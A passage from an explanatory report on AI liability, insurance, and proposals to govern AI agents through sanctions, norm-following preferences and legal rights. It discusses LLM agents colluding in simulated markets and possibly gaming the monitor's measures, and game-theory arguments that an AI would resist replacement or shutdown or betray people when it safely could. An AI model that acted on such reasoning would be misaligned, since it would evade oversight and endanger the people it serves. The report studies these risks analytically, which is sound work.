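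A law that required $10 billion of cover today would therefore effectively ban careful developers as well as careless ones. CSIS describes an industry proposal to build capacity in layers, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that.

Standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April, though some insurers that can use the exclusions do not plan to. Cyber insurers have instead added AI cover, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

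Whether an AI exclusion applies to a non-LLM system depends on the exclusion's wording. An exclusion for generative AI would probably not affect a pricing algorithm or LeCun's planner, and for Evo 2 it would depend on how the policy defined the term. The insurer Berkley has introduced a much broader exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which would apply to all three. The new exclusions change little for catastrophes, because policies already exclude events such as war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout.

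### The law in late 2026

According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Software now counts as a product whatever its architecture, so the directive covers a robot's world model as well as a chatbot. But it doesn't cover an agent that a lab keeps in-house, because the lab hasn't placed it on the market. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes Evo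 2. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult when nobody knows how safe a new kind of system should be. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the original directive largely ineffective.

The US relies mostly on state accident law. California's SB 53 doesn't focus on who pays for harm, and the final version of SB 813 dropped the protection from lawsuits that earlier drafts had offered certified developers. An Ohio bill that was still in committee in August 2026 would give such protection. It would presume that a developer isn't liable for a risk that a licensed verifier has checked, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or concealment.

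American software makers can also disclaim liability in their contracts, which makers of physical products can no longer do, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. These contracts don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as those infected by an engineered virus.

Many prominent AI lawsuits concern chatbots, including one against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Others concern social media, where the algorithms that choose what users see are mostly not LLMs. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive platforms.

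## Laws, markets and rights for AI agents themselves

Liability, audits and bans put pressure on developers. Some researchers would instead change the incentives of the AI system itself, by fining it, suspending it or letting it own property it could lose. Their proposals matter most for agents that act for long periods without supervision, since a developer may not know what such an agent is doing.

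### Why a reward function is like a contract

In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets, compared a reward function to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. They work anyway because courts and social norms fill the gaps.

Suppose a café pays a waiter a bonus for bringing tea quickly. The contract doesn't mention children playing on the floor, but the waiter still walks around them because he would hate to scald a child, other people would be furious, and a court could order compensation. A robot rewarded for speed has only its reward function to guide it, so if that function leaves out children, the robot has no reason to avoid them.

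In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) use the comparison to explain why nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, even when its developer chose the reward. Developers could try to write better reward functions, as Byrnes hopes to. They could also build something like courts around the agent.

### Sanctions and ways back

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a published rulebook called a governance graph. It gives each agent a standing, such as "active" or "fined", and lists what moves an agent from one standing to another. Software applies the rules based only on agents' visible actions. Each rule states who must do what and the penalty for not doing it. Instructions in a prompt usually carry no penalty, so an agent may ignore them when it has something to gain.

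A companion paper, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*, tests the idea in a simulated market. Two firms each decide how much to make of products A and B, and the price of each product falls as the firms make more of it. Firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50, and its competitor has the opposite costs. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each has one product to itself. A violation might go like this:

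1. Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, and its competitor does the reverse. Firm 1 earns $1,800 a round. If both firms competed in both products, it would earn about $1,444.
2. A program called the Oracle measures how concentrated each market is by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. An equal split gives 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. The Oracle finds a 1 and opens a case.
3. A program called the Controller checks which moves the graph allows and changes Firm 1's standing from "active" to "warning". Firm 1 pays nothing yet, but it receives a notice that it is under review.
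4. Firm 1 carries on, so the Controller fines it 35% of the round's profit. It keeps $1,170, which is less than it would earn by competing. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% if it persists.
5. If even this fails, the Controller can suspend Firm 1 for several rounds, during which it can't produce anything.
6. Firm 1 can recover by making both products again. Competition would bring the concentration down to about 0.54, and the rules allow relief at 0.65 or below. Two clean rounds earn a credit that reduces the fine, and Firm 1 can then return to "active".

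(The profits use the demand formula from an earlier study that the test replicates, and the sequence is an illustration.)

Sanctions deter a violation when

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ gain from the violation.

Firm 1 gains $356 a round by dividing the market, and its first fine is $630. That fine alone is enough to deter it if the chance of being fined is at least 57%, even if Firm 1 doesn't care about buyers.

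### The test on simulated markets

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three language models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to run the firms. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion written into the agents' prompts, and 90 with the governance graph. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market became.

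| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 markets. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

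This is good evidence that consequences work better than prohibition alone, at least for these models. But the researchers scored collusion using the same two measures the Oracle monitored, concentration and specialisation, so agents could have learned to keep those numbers low while keeping prices high in another way. The researchers had also tuned the fines in earlier trials, and the agents got regular notices about how to recover, so it's unclear how much the fines contributed on their own. In one market, an agent that faced losing 100% of its profits still had no clean rounds recorded in round 25.

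### Would it work on other kinds of AI?

Pierucci and colleagues say that the same rulebook could govern language models, reinforcement learners and programs that follow fixed rules, because it depends only on agents' visible behavior. The test doesn't show this, because every agent in it was a language model that could read the notices.

A Q-learner that sets prices can't read a warning. Its owner could add its standing to the situations in its table, but four possible standings would increase the table from 3,375 cells to 13,500. The program would learn to avoid fines only after many of them, and only if its owner subtracted them from the profit it learns from.

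The Oracle would also need different signals. Two Q-learners that both charge 1.78 sell about the same amount, so the market looks evenly divided. The Oracle has a signal for firms whose quantities stay suspiciously similar, but honest competitors with equal costs could also trigger it.

### Identities, licences and records

A fine does little to deter an agent that can abandon its identity and take a new one. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Distributional AGI Safety* addresses this problem for economies of agents. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, general intelligence might emerge from many specialised agents that trade and delegate work to one another, even if none of them is generally intelligent alone. Checking each agent separately could then miss dangers that arise from their interaction.

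The DeepMind researchers want markets that reward safe conduct. They also want each agent to have a permanent cryptographic identity, a record of its actions that nobody can alter, and contracts written in code that check whether it has kept to its task. Their proposal is much broader than the governance graph, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have tested only on pairs of firms.

Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give agents a reason to behave well. One possibility is a licence that an agent needs before it can make deals, linked to a public record of its violations. Customers could avoid agents with bad records, which would give an agent seeking future business a reason to protect its reputation.

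Licences would be hard to apply to software that its owner can copy. If one of a thousand copies commits fraud, the others probably have the same flaw, so a regulator might have to suspend all of them. A good record is also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave if it keeps learning, like the ones Silver and Sutton want. For a Q-learner, it would be more useful to license the firm, which can't escape its record by training a new program.

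### A car that prefers to obey the law

Sanctions leave an agent's preferences alone. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, build the law into the preferences instead. Their agent is a non-LLM system based on active inference, a theory from the life sciences about how living things perceive and act. It estimates hidden facts about its surroundings, predicts what it would observe after each possible action, and chooses the action with the lowest

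risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the gap between what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is how little the agent could learn about the hidden facts from those observations.

Constant and colleagues simulated a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car can cross a solid line to let the vehicle pass, though other drivers may honk, or it can wait until the line becomes dashed. The car's preferences depend on the legal context, which is one of the facts hidden from it.

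Suppose that in ordinary traffic the car gives staying in its lane a preference of 99% and crossing 1%, and that in an emergency these become 10% and 90%. If it ignores ambiguity and knows where each action leads, the risk is −ln(preference):

| | Ordinary traffic | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Cross the line | 4.61 | 0.11 |

If the car isn't sure which context it is in, it can average the risks. It then crosses once it thinks the chance of an emergency is above about 68%. (The numbers are invented.)

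The researchers present the simulation as a proof of principle that an agent can settle a conflict between two legal rules in this way. The car would also obey when nobody could punish it, which a fine can't achieve. But the programmers had already decided which rules mattered and how strongly the car should prefer to follow them. The simulation doesn't show that the car could handle a situation the programmers had left out, so it doesn't solve the problem of incomplete contracts. The car's obedience also depends on recognising the context, and someone might get it to cross the line by playing a recorded siren.

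### Why Salib and Goldstein want AI rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI agents make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue mainly that these rights would protect people, whether or not AIs can suffer.

They have in mind AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have at least moderate power to affect the world. They call these AIs long-term planning agents, a term from the article that proposes banning such agents. The argument depends on these traits, not on architecture, so it would apply to Silver's superlearner or Byrnes's brain-like AGI, but not to Evo 2.

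Under today's law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds an AI sharing 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its goals once replaced, so it has good reason to resist, which gives the developer even more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs in this table are invented, and each pair lists the payoff to people first and the payoff to the AI second.

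| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, people get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. According to Salib and Goldstein, a simple right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful, and it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off.

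Trade can benefit both people and AIs. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it if one side broke it, but courts could enforce many small contracts. Suppose trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and each year counts 90% as much as the one before. Trade is then worth a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to each side, but only if they stay at peace.

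| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by keeping the peace if the other does, but it still does best by attacking if the other attacks. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice only if a side thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 75%. The argument also assumes that courts will enforce an AI's contracts against people, that the AI believes this, and that people will continue to have something worth buying. The table treats all people as a single player, although one reckless company might be enough to start a conflict.

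Property also gives an AI something to lose, so Salib and Goldstein think the law could punish AIs for violence or fraud, much as it fines corporations. However, victims could be worse off if courts let an AI's property replace its developer's liability. A developer could give a dangerous agent $10,000 and argue that victims should claim from the agent. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well.

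### When cooperation stops paying

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes raises a problem for any plan that relies on cooperation being in an agent's interest. He thinks an agent that gains by cooperating in 95% of situations wouldn't cooperate in the other 5%, because it would lack the social drives that make people behave well even when they would gain by cheating. He thinks people who expect it to cooperate anyway share a misunderstanding with psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others, which only makes the psychopaths better at faking empathy.

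Even if each year brings only a 5% chance that the agent could safely betray people, the chance of at least one such opportunity in 20 years is 64%. Good behaviour before such an opportunity would prove little, as with the tests that Cohen criticises.

The problem gets worse as an agent becomes more powerful. Suppose it could almost certainly win a conflict and then do people's work itself, which raises its payoff from attacking peaceful people from 5 to 9. Peace is still worth 8, so the AI now does better by attacking, no matter what people do. People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack first, while they still could.

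Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or fill in 100 forms, and a person can do 1 unit of research or fill in 10 forms. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to fill in a form it could do 10 units of research, whereas the person could do only a tenth of a unit in the time they take. Both gain if the AI gives the person one unit of research for each form the person fills in. Economists call this comparative advantage.

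Comparative advantage explains why trading with people can be better for the AI than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than taking what they have. People need land and energy to live, and the AI might gain more by seizing these if it could use them to run copies of itself that filled in more than 10 forms an hour.

People could lose out even without violence. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. The multiplying machines take over, and people end up with nothing to consume.

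Salib and Goldstein aim to make Byrnes's 5% of situations rarer, so they don't need an AI to be kind in them. They point out that corporations also have goals of their own, and that countries which depend on each other's trade are less likely to go to war. Both comparisons are only partly reassuring, because people run corporations and a government can dissolve one, and countries at peace usually can't conquer each other easily.

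They accept that rights won't solve every problem, but argue that where rights make any difference, it will probably be for the better. This is reasonable for an AI that is already overwhelmingly strong, since it could attack with or without rights. It is less convincing for an AI that becomes strong by spending what it earns, and in their own example people pay the AI in computing power.

If many AI agents were about equally powerful, each would have a reason to support courts that protected its property from the others. But Byrnes expects a single superintelligence that could stop any competitor from emerging, and it wouldn't need courts. Even equally powerful agents might not need courts to cooperate with each other. Hadfield and Koh note that agents able to read each other's source code could commit to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma without one. People have no source code to show,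 so they might be left out of such agreements.

Salib and Goldstein would also let the law punish an AI for gathering too much power. A limit on the computing power an AI may own would fit their proposal, but a government would have to set the limit while courts could still enforce it.
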